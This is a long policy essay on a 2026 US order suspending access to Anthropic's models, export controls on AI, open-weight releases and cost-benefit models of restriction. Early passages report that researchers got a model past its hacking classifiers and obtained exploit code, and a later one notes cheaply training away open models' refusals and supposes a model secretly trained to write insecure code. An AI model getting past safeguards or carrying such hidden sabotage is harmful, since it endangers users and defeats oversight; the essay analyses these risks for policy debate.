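On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners who use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite the classifiers. In one case, they also got code from it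 showing how to exploit a flaw.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign staff in its own offices. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

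The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable. Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the researchers had found only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7.

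Anthropic had a clear incentive to play the problem down, but it named the models it had tested, while the government published no evidence of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's assessment of the risks. He also said the decision had not gone through the interdepartmental review that ordinary licence applications get (S&P Global, 2026).

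On 26 June, Lutnick let listed trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with computing power to test them.

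The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argues that export controls work only on physical goods, which inspectors can count and trace. Users can disguise their location, and an American can pass a model's answers to anyone. This is a good argument against sorting users by nationality, but it doesn't show that hosted models can't be controlled, since the model in this case was shut off by midnight. A developer could also check identities, as banks do. Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown so it could collect users' nationality. Such checks would stop most ordinary foreign users, but probably not a Chinese lab willing to open accounts through front companies.

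### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question and reads the answer, it isn't obvious that Anthropic has exported anything. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three things that might be the export.

The weights are the easiest thing to cover under the law, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who handle them.

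A second legal theory is that the controlled item is the model's answer. American rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled goods, which might include working code for a cyberattack. But on this theory the government could restrict only dangerous answers, which are hard to define. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) describes a similar problem with "intrusion software", which the Wassenaar countries agreed to control in 2013. The definition also covered tools that companies use to test their own defences, and the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule after security researchers objected.

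The third is access itself, which Lutnick's letter restricted. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no code or technology. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

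The government's best reply is that access gives away some of the technology if a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes recover a finished program's source code, yet the rules on showing technology to foreigners inside the United States don't cover finished programs. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so it might justify limiting how many a customer can ask, but not refusing to answer the person in Toronto at all.

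Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that he had some factual basis for worrying about those countries, but he also applied the requirement to Canada and Britain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce regularly sends private letters of this kind to chip companies, but those are usually about particular customers, while this one covered everyone in the world who wasn't American.

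Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. Because Commerce lifted the controls a week later, the court may never rule on the main question. The critics have the better reading of the existing rules, but Congress could change those rules by passing the remote-access bill. In November, BIS avoided the problem when it restricted Chinese companies' use of rented compute by requiring a licence for the chips going into a data centre rather than for the customer's use of them.

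### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a less restrictive procedure in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The executive order states that nothing in the section on this procedure authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

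On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, the administration cleared a general release.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes the president, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the political right, reaches the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Their best evidence is Kessler's answer when Congress asked what would happen if a developer didn't come forward. He said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

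A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product will probably treat a request as an instruction. But the arrangement lacks some of what makes licensing tolerable. An exporter applying to ship H200s can read the performance limits and count the chips. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but declined to publish it. In October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). A developer can't show that it meets a secret standard, and the public can't check whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

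Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures. So the dispute in June was more about how the government used this power than whether it should have it. But the US government has no such power over a lab in China that publishes its model weights.

### What is left after publication

When Anthropic learned of a weakness in Fable, it trained a new classifier and put it between the model and every user. A developer can't do this once it has published a model's weights, because users can run the model themselves and leave the classifier out. They can also train away the model's refusals of dangerous requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of doing so at a few thousand dollars of compute for one recent Chinese model. The developer also can't recall copies that users have already downloaded.

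That leaves three points at which to act. The first is before release, when the developer can test the model and decide who gets it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the Chinese lab Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, gave access to its GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Defenders can use such a period to fix security flaws before everyone else has the model. A government could also require developers to get permission before publishing a model, as Beijing has proposed for the most powerful Chinese models. In the United States, such a requirement would face the same free-speech objections that encryption controls did. Mark and Scher also apply their warning about prior restraint to limits on hosted access.

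The second place to restrict access is the hardware, since a large model still needs chips to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 20 H200s if each parameter takes one byte. A cloud company could ask what a customer renting three eight-chip servers plans to do with them. But many legitimate businesses rent that much, and November's remote-access rule applies only above about 760 H200s. Cloud providers can more easily notice someone running thousands of copies at once, and a large attack needs many copies. Smaller models need fewer chips, so they will be harder to notice.

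Third, a developer can remove material on attacking computers from the training data, so that the model is less capable of such attacks even if someone bypasses its safeguards.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in late October 2026 and whose weights it published on 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

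The new model would have gained 57.5 points over the old one, and the filtering took away 9.5 of them:

9.5 ÷ 57.5 ≈ 17 per cent,

or about a sixth. Put another way, the filtered model fails twice as often, on 19 per cent of tasks instead of 9.5. An attacker would notice that on a long job where every step has to work, but the published model is still a far better hacker than the one before it.

The remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wants to improve. A model that is good at finding mistakes in its own code will also be good at finding them in other people's code. Maier (2026) adds in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in later training. Anyone with the weights and a collection of hacking examples can add to that training, though teaching a missing skill should take more work than removing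 a refusal. Still, Moonshot measured the dangerous ability, accepted a lower score and told the public about it, though no American rule required it to.

Filters on hosted models may also limit what rivals can copy from them. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hard exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one possible explanation. The White House alleges that Moonshot trained the model on Claude's answers, and if it did, those answers would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block it. But a lab can also teach these skills through its own training. Z.ai, for example, had GLM-5.3 practise finding flaws in controlled environments.

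### Marginal risk

Whether a release is too dangerous depends partly on what attackers can already get. Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to the danger that would exist without it. Let D(x) be the harm to expect each month when the best model attackers can use has ability x. If they already have a model of ability a, and a developer publishes a better one of ability m, the marginal risk is

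T × [D(m) − D(a)],

where T is the number of months before someone else would have published a model as good as m. Suppose attackers do $100 million of damage a month with the old model and would do $130 million with the new one (these figures are invented). If an equivalent was five months away, publishing adds $150 million of damage. If it was two months away, publishing adds $60 million, and if one is already out, close to nothing.

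As open models approach the frontier, publishing another one adds less to what is already available, so withholding it achieves less. In tests of hacking ability, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier, a shorter lag than in 2025. AISI cautioned that the shorter lag did not indicate how soon open models would match the jump that came with Mythos Preview.

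Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If open models stayed four months behind that trend, they should have needed about

7 + 4 = 11 months

to match it. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported after only five that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a comparable level. The committee doesn't name the developer in its foreword, and a closed lab has some interest in warning about open rivals. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, had found in July that GLM-5.2 was only about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model from February. But if the September report is right, Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview gained less than half the time that the trend implied.

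The concept is easy to misuse. A developer may compare its open model with a hosted one of equal ability, but the hosted model blocks many attacks and its owner can ban the attacker. The proper comparison is with what a criminal can actually do. Another problem is that small additions accumulate. If each release raises the expected damage by 10 per cent over the last, every developer can say that its own contribution is minor, yet after ten releases the damage has grown by a factor of

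1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6.

Marginal risk is a sensible test when one company decides whether to release a model, but a poor one for a whole industry, because it is measured with everyone else's releases held fixed.

It is also fair to judge the June order by whether the ability it restricted was already available elsewhere. Anthropic, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, has since begun drafting a way to score techniques for bypassing safeguards, and one of its four criteria is how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the bypass that led to the shutdown would score very low on that criterion. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick at the time whether open-weight models had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, two days before they wrote, so people in Canada could download it that week even though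 they couldn't use Fable. GLM-5.2 was the weaker model, and eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* found no evidence that it broadly matched the Mythos models. Lutnick could therefore still argue that the order protected something, but he would have to point to abilities that Amazon's researchers hadn't unlocked.

### American companies and Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They had spent seven months looking at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which made the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where an assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges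 a day with guests and hosts. The parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed don't accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's telephone equipment. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen worry that companies will depend on Chinese developers, who may raise prices or stop publishing their models. They also think a Chinese model could behave badly in ways that ordinary tests miss. They describe attacks on several South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

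Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports twelve recommendations from the chairmen. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and the sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. They also want companies to list the models in their products, and an American programme to develop open-weight models.

There is a good case against the limits. Using Qwen is different from using Huawei equipment, because a carrier relies on the manufacturer for repairs and updates, while Airbnb can keep using its copy of Qwen whatever Alibaba does. Alibaba also can't see the conversations unless Airbnb sends them. The chairmen estimate that replacing a model can take months, which is costly, but much less so than removing equipment from a national network. A company that switched to a closed American model would also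 face a new risk, because the US government had just shown that it could cut off access to one overnight.

The limits also wouldn't prevent attacks like the ones in Korea. Federal contracting rules don't constrain criminals, who can download the same model whether or not DoorDash uses it. The chairmen don't distinguish the danger of relying on a Chinese model from the danger of someone attacking with one, and restrictions on American buyers affect only the first.

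Hidden behaviour is a better reason for such bans. If a developer trained a model to write subtly insecure code in rare circumstances, running it on American servers wouldn't help, and testers might never trigger the behaviour. That risk matters a great deal in software for a power station but hardly at all in a summary of a complaint about a holiday flat, so a ban limited to critical software is easier to defend than the general alarm in the foreword. But a rule based on a model's country of origin would miss a sabotaged American model and could exclude a harmless Chinese one.

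House committee chairmen acknowledged in a July letter (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026) that companies choose Chinese models for their ability, low cost and flexibility. Any limit on these models will be unpopular until an American developer offers something similar. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would address this by promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones.

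### Restriction by one country

Attackers can use the best model that anyone publishes, so their access depends on the most permissive capable developer. When Chinese labs already publish the strongest open models, stopping an American company from publishing a weaker one doesn't protect anyone from hacking. Holding back Mythos Preview was different, because in April no one else was offering anything like it. This gave defenders a few months, which were useful only if they used the time to fix software.

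Before the June shutdown, Anthropic's partners had used its models to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, though finding a flaw is quicker than getting every user to install the repair. The Commerce Department's order then cut those partners off from Mythos 5 for two weeks. A restriction meant to gain time should give defenders the model before attackers, but during those two weeks neither group could use it, while Chinese labs kept working.

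A longer delay would need Chinese developers to hold back as well. Moonshot's filtering and Z.ai's staged release suggest that some of them see the danger much as American labs do, and Beijing's draft controls would let it stop a publication. The two governments could agree that developers may not publish the weights of a model that passes certain hacking tests. Checking compliance would be easier than in most arms control, since each side could download and test the other's open models, but they would find a violation only after the weights were out.

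## What restrictions cost and when the cost is worth paying

American companies that lost Chinese customers to export controls have struggled to replace them, according to *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024). The researchers collected by hand the dates on which the Commerce Department put Chinese companies and institutions on its restricted lists, then used a commercial database to find the American companies that had been supplying them.

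Share prices gave the quickest measure. From ten days before each announcement to twenty days after, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5 per cent further than standard models of the stock market would predict. That came to $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all 156. This is a one-off loss of market value, and it already includes the profits investors expected the companies to lose in later years.

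To measure slower effects, Crosignani and colleagues compared the suppliers with exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, over the three years before and after the controls. Revenue, profits and employment fell at the affected suppliers, and banks lent to them on tighter terms, but their spending on buildings and equipment did not fall significantly. The suppliers also cut ties with unlisted Chinese companies, perhaps because they feared that those companies would pass the goods on. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024) reports that the suppliers ended 50 to 75 per cent more of their relationships with Chinese customers and started 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. In three years the suppliers did not find customers at home or in allied countries to make up for the loss. The Chinese companies, by contrast, found new Chinese suppliers and bought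 more from foreign companies that the controls didn't reach.

The share-price data end in 2022 and cover lists of restricted buyers rather than the rules on AI chips. Most of the suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery, and few had other buyers waiting.

### Research spending

Lower profits matter more to the dispute over AI if they reduce research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, which critics of an AI race have cited, sorted thirty firms by whether their managers had told investors that the controls affected the firm, and compared the two years before each set of controls with the two years after. After Washington restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, research spending rose by about 30 per cent in both groups, and patent filings rose by 21 per cent at the affected firms and 12 per cent at the others. After the rules of October 2022, research spending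 rose by 68 per cent at the affected firms and 27 per cent at the others. It was too early to count patents for the second period.

The study suggests that any harm the 2022 export controls did to research was small compared with the boom in the chip industry. It doesn't show that export controls are good for research. The rules hit companies that sell AI chips or the equipment and memory needed for them, during the biggest boom in the industry's history, and these companies might have spent even more on research without the controls.

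The largest estimate of harm comes from a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which technology companies help to fund. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) puts the loss at $77 billion in the first year, but that is for a hypothetical ban on selling China any chips at all, including the ones in cars and phones. The figure is simply what American companies sold there in 2024. Chinese customers bought $151.3 billion of chips, and American companies supplied 50.7 per cent of them:

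$151.3 billion × 0.507 ≈ $77 billion.

ITIF then assumes that companies go on spending 17.7 per cent of revenue on research, so research falls by

$77 billion × 0.177 ≈ $14 billion,

or about a quarter of the industry's total. In its mildest scenario, in which blacklists cost American companies a tenth of their Chinese sales, they lose $7.7 billion in sales and a little over $1 billion in research. That is closer to what Washington has actually done. ITIF also expects Chinese chipmakers to pick up only $9 billion of the $77 billion, because it divides the lost sales according to each country's current market share. South Korean companies would gain $21 billion. If allies don't join a control, then, they may profit from it more than China does.

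None of these estimates includes the cost of Chinese retaliation. China banned Micron's memory chips from critical infrastructure in 2023, and ITIF notes that Micron now intends to stop supplying server chips there. In October 2025, ten days after the United States extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers everywhere need for magnets and electronics. The two governments suspended the blacklist extension and the rare earth controls after Trump and Xi met that month, but for a few weeks the possible cost of the US controls was far larger than lost chip sales.

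### Nvidia's sales to China

ITIF's estimate of lost research depends on research spending following revenue, which Nvidia's accounts make possible to check. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China came in the third quarter of its fiscal 2027, from 27 July to 25 October 2026, when its total revenue was $115.8 billion:

2.4 ÷ 115.8 ≈ 2 per cent.

In the same quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, nearly twelve times its licensed sales to China. Its operating expenses, including research, totaled $9.2 billion.

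Nvidia's accounts show that it spent $7.05 billion on research in the previous quarter, 64 per cent more than a year earlier. Revenue grew by 106 per cent over the same period, so research fell from 9.2 to 7.3 per cent of revenue. Nvidia therefore doesn't spend a fixed share of its revenue on research, and it has enough spare cash to lose 2 per cent of its sales without having to cut research.

An earlier shock supports the same conclusion. The licence requirement for the H20 chip in April 2025 left Nvidia with unsold stock and a $4.5 billion charge. Its research spending still rose, from $4.0 billion in that quarter to $4.3 billion in the next.

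Huang could fairly object that Nvidia's Chinese sales are small because of the controls, so the right comparison is with what it could have sold. According to an opinion column for Fox News, American chipmakers lose $50 billion in sales and $35 billion in profit every year. Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion if it meets its forecast for the final quarter, and $50 billion would be 12 per cent of that. If Nvidia lost all $50 billion and cut research in proportion, it would spend about $3.4 billion a year less on research, based on its spending in the July quarter. That would be a serious loss, but the calculation assumes that Nvidia had another $50 billion of chips to sell.

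The new controls probably didn't cost Nvidia sales. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026) reports that the finance chief, Colette Kress, said on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply despite the controls. The company had promised its suppliers $390 billion and still couldn't fill its orders.

What a control costs the seller therefore depends on how much of the refused trade it can move elsewhere. If it refuses sales worth R and makes a share s of them to other customers, it loses

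R × (1 − s).

For the H20, s was close to zero because few customers outside China wanted a deliberately slowed chip. For the H200, which Nvidia sells everywhere, s should be high during a shortage. It may be below one because some American customers now want only newer chips, but the memory and packaging that go into an H200 can often go into a newer chip instead. The suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied were more like the H20 case.

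Nvidia can also absorb lost sales unusually easily because it owns no chip factories. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* reports that American semiconductor companies spent nearly $50 billion on capital in 2022, and a company with its own factories has to recover that cost from its sales. Makers of chipmaking equipment would have lost some of their sales anyway, since China set out to replace foreign machines before Washington tightened its controls, as CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes.

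The shortage could also end. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, thinks the next round of orders depends on how much Nvidia's customers earn from AI (quoted in Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*). If those orders fall, sales to a large Chinese market would help offset the loss, so the same control would cost Nvidia much more than it did in 2026.

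### What users lose

Users lose too, but there is less evidence about their losses. The best estimate for open-weight models comes from Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). They found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, yet handled 80 per cent of the work in their data. They estimated that users could have saved another $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models that were cheaper and at least as good.

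That is money users could have saved but didn't. Their prices also give a rough idea of what open models were already saving people. Let a unit of work cost 1 on an open model and 6 on a closed one. Open models did 20 per cent of the work, so all users together paid

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.0.

Without open models, they would have paid 6.0, or 20 per cent more. Nagle and Yue's figures imply that users spent about $35 billion in total, so open models saved them at most about $7 billion that year, unless competition from open models also kept closed ones cheap. The saving was smaller if some users would have used less AI at the higher price. The estimate also leaves out benefits other than price, such as a hospital being able to keep its records on its own machines. Both the market and the open models have grown a great deal since 2025.

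Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) estimated that rewriting the world's most widely used open-source software would cost $4.15 billion if it were done once, but $8.8 trillion if every company had to write its own copy. The second figure is a poor guide to what a ban would cost, because companies would buy shared commercial software instead.

People would also lose less under a rule against publishing powerful new weights than if they lost all open models. They would keep the models they had already downloaded and miss only the improvement from the next one while the rule lasted.

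Countries with little compute have more to lose from some restrictions than from others. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only about 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated the same year that AI could raise growth in rich countries by more than twice as much as in poor ones, partly because rich countries are better prepared to use it. Export controls explain little of that gap. Even the AI Diffusion Rule let a buyer in most countries have about 1,700 H200s a year without using up the national allocation, and at $30,000 each those would cost

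1,700 × $30,000 ≈ $51 million.

Few buyers in the poorest countries could spend that much on chips. The 16 H200s needed to hold a 2-trillion-parameter model cost only about $480,000, so losing open weights would hurt these countries more. A country with neither open weights nor dependable hosted access loses most of what AI could offer.

### The break-even calculation

A restriction is worth its cost if it prevents enough expected harm. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe without the restriction, e the share of that probability that the restriction removes, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and B the benefits that people forgo. The restriction pays when

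p × e × L > B.

Suppose a set of controls costs $50 billion a year, the column's figure for lost chip sales, and lasts five years, so B is $250 billion. Take L to be $20 trillion, somewhat more than the IMF's estimate of the output lost to Covid-19. The controls then have to lower the probability of catastrophe by

250 billion ÷ 20 trillion = 1.25 percentage points.

If the probability was 5 per cent to begin with, they must remove a quarter of it. Changing one input at a time gives the following:

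| Input changed | Required fall in probability (percentage points) | Share of a 5% risk that must go |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 25% |
| True cost is 35% of lost sales | 0.44 | 9% |
| Cost is $200 billion a year | 5 | All of it |
| Loss is $2 trillion | 12.5 | Impossible |
| Loss is the death of every American | 0.007 | 0.15% |

The second row uses the top of Elwell's range for the share of a lost sale that the economy actually loses. The last row values each of 340 million lives at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. In the first row, the restriction must cut the risk by 1.25 points to be worth its cost, which even a perfect control can't do if the starting risk, p, is only 1 per cent.

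The result depends most on the loss L, and once L includes extinction, the calculation justifies almost any restriction. That is a reason to doubt the calculation as well as to worry about AI. A change in risk of one part in 14,000 is enough to justify a control or rule it out, depending on whether the risk falls or rises, and nobody can estimate the effect of chip controls that precisely.

Whether a control lowers the risk at all is therefore the more important question. For example, suppose chip controls cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5 to 4 per cent but raise the chance of a war over Taiwan by half a percentage point. Bloomberg Economics has put the cost of such a war at $10 trillion. The expected benefit is

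0.01 × $20 trillion − 0.005 × $10 trillion = $150 billion,

which is less than the $250 billion the controls cost. Those probabilities are invented, but the mechanism is the one that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe when they predict that a widening gap will lead to sabotage. A control can also cut off the people who fix software, as the order of June 2026 did.

Anyone weighing a restriction must also choose whose benefits to count. An American official may leave out a Chinese hospital's losses, or even count damage to Chinese industry as a gain. Someone who cares equally about everyone must include the hospital in B, which makes the loss from denying chips to a country of 1.4 billion people look much larger.

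### Growth against survival

Multiplying dollars by probabilities works badly when AI could make everyone many times richer or kill them all. The Stanford economist Charles Jones models that case in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by g = 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it has a δ = 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to use AI before stopping for good. By then consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−δT).

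One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Jones takes v to be about 6 in the United States today. The extra growth is then worth 10 per cent of a year's consumption, and the risk costs 1 per cent × 6 = 6 per cent, so society should start. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, the cost would be 12 per cent and society should never start.

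As people get richer, v rises, because life becomes better and an extra dollar adds less to it. Society should stop when v reaches g ÷ δ = 10. How soon that happens depends on how steeply the value of extra income falls, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When income doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. The results are very different:

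| γ | Years of AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are, so continuing with AI always offers a large gain. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and each doubling of income closes half the remaining gap, so people near the limit would risk everything for a small gain. Economists commonly use values from 1 to 3, so reasonable assumptions can lead to recommendations of anywhere from two to forty years of AI.

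Medical progress changes this result. A longer life is the same kind of good as the one that extinction would take away, and it doesn't lose its value as people get richer. Suppose AI cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1 per cent to half a per cent, and people discount the future by 1 per cent a year. The value of an expected lifetime, ignoring income, rises from

1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01) = 50 to 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.005) ≈ 67.

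People who cared only about their own lives would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25 per cent to get that. Jones likewise finds that large cuts in mortality can justify much greater risks even when γ is high. Most people would probably find that conclusion appalling, partly because it gives no weight to children who haven't been born.

In a later paper, Jones argues that society should spend far more on reducing the risk. He notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output in the pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. By that standard, spending $50 billion a year, less than 0.2 per cent of American output, would be cheap if it reduced the risk by a similar amount.

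His model fits a worldwide pause better than an export control because it has one decision-maker who can stop AI everywhere. When the United States refuses to sell chips to China, American labs keep developing AI, so any risk from them remains, while Chinese users lose some of the growth from AI.

### Going slowly at first

In Jones's model, society knows the risk from the beginning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask what to do when people learn about the risk over time. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster that damages the sectors using it, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

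Every year without a disaster makes the danger look smaller. Suppose people start with a 20 per cent belief that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one would reveal itself at a rate of 10 per cent a year. After ten quiet years, their belief should fall to

(0.2 × e^(−1)) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × e^(−1)) ≈ 8 per cent.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster, beginning in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. They also find that if the damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement calls for slower adoption. The largest gains come later, so a short delay gives up relatively little, while a mistake that people can't reverse does more damage as the technology grows more powerful. Unregulated companies adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. A single tax on every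 sector helps but generally isn't enough, because the sectors differ.

This argument for caution differs from Jones's because it depends mainly on learning and on mistakes that can't be undone. It would be stronger if each extra dollar matters much less as people get richer, since the gains that caution postpones would go to people who were already richer.

The model supports limiting particular uses of AI, such as running a power grid, more than it supports limiting particular countries. A chip licence is an imprecise way to limit uses, because the same H200 can serve a safe sector or a dangerous one. The model also includes only one regulator, so it doesn't cover cases where slowing down lets a less careful rival get ahead.

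The case for waiting is weaker if people learn about the dangers mainly by using AI. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 after Anthropic had released it. Developers can learn nearly as much from a small release to people who are trying to break a model as from a large one, at much lower risk, but some problems appear only with millions of users.

### Lives lost to delay

Delay has a cost in lives as well as money. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a restriction postpones that by six months. The delay costs

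60 million × 0.1 × 0.5 = 3 million lives.

Supporters of restriction rarely mention a number like this, though many of them also expect AI to transform medicine. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

3 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.04 percentage points.

But if the danger is a pandemic that would kill 20 million people, a restriction that causes a six-month delay must lower the chance of that pandemic by 15 percentage points to be justified, which very few restrictions could do. Someone who fears extinction can therefore accept the delay fairly easily, while someone who fears only lesser disasters needs strong evidence that it would prevent one.

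Chip controls aimed at China would cause only part of such a delay, because a drug that researchers discover using chips in Texas can still reach patients in Hangzhou, though perhaps later than if Chinese laboratories had also been searching.
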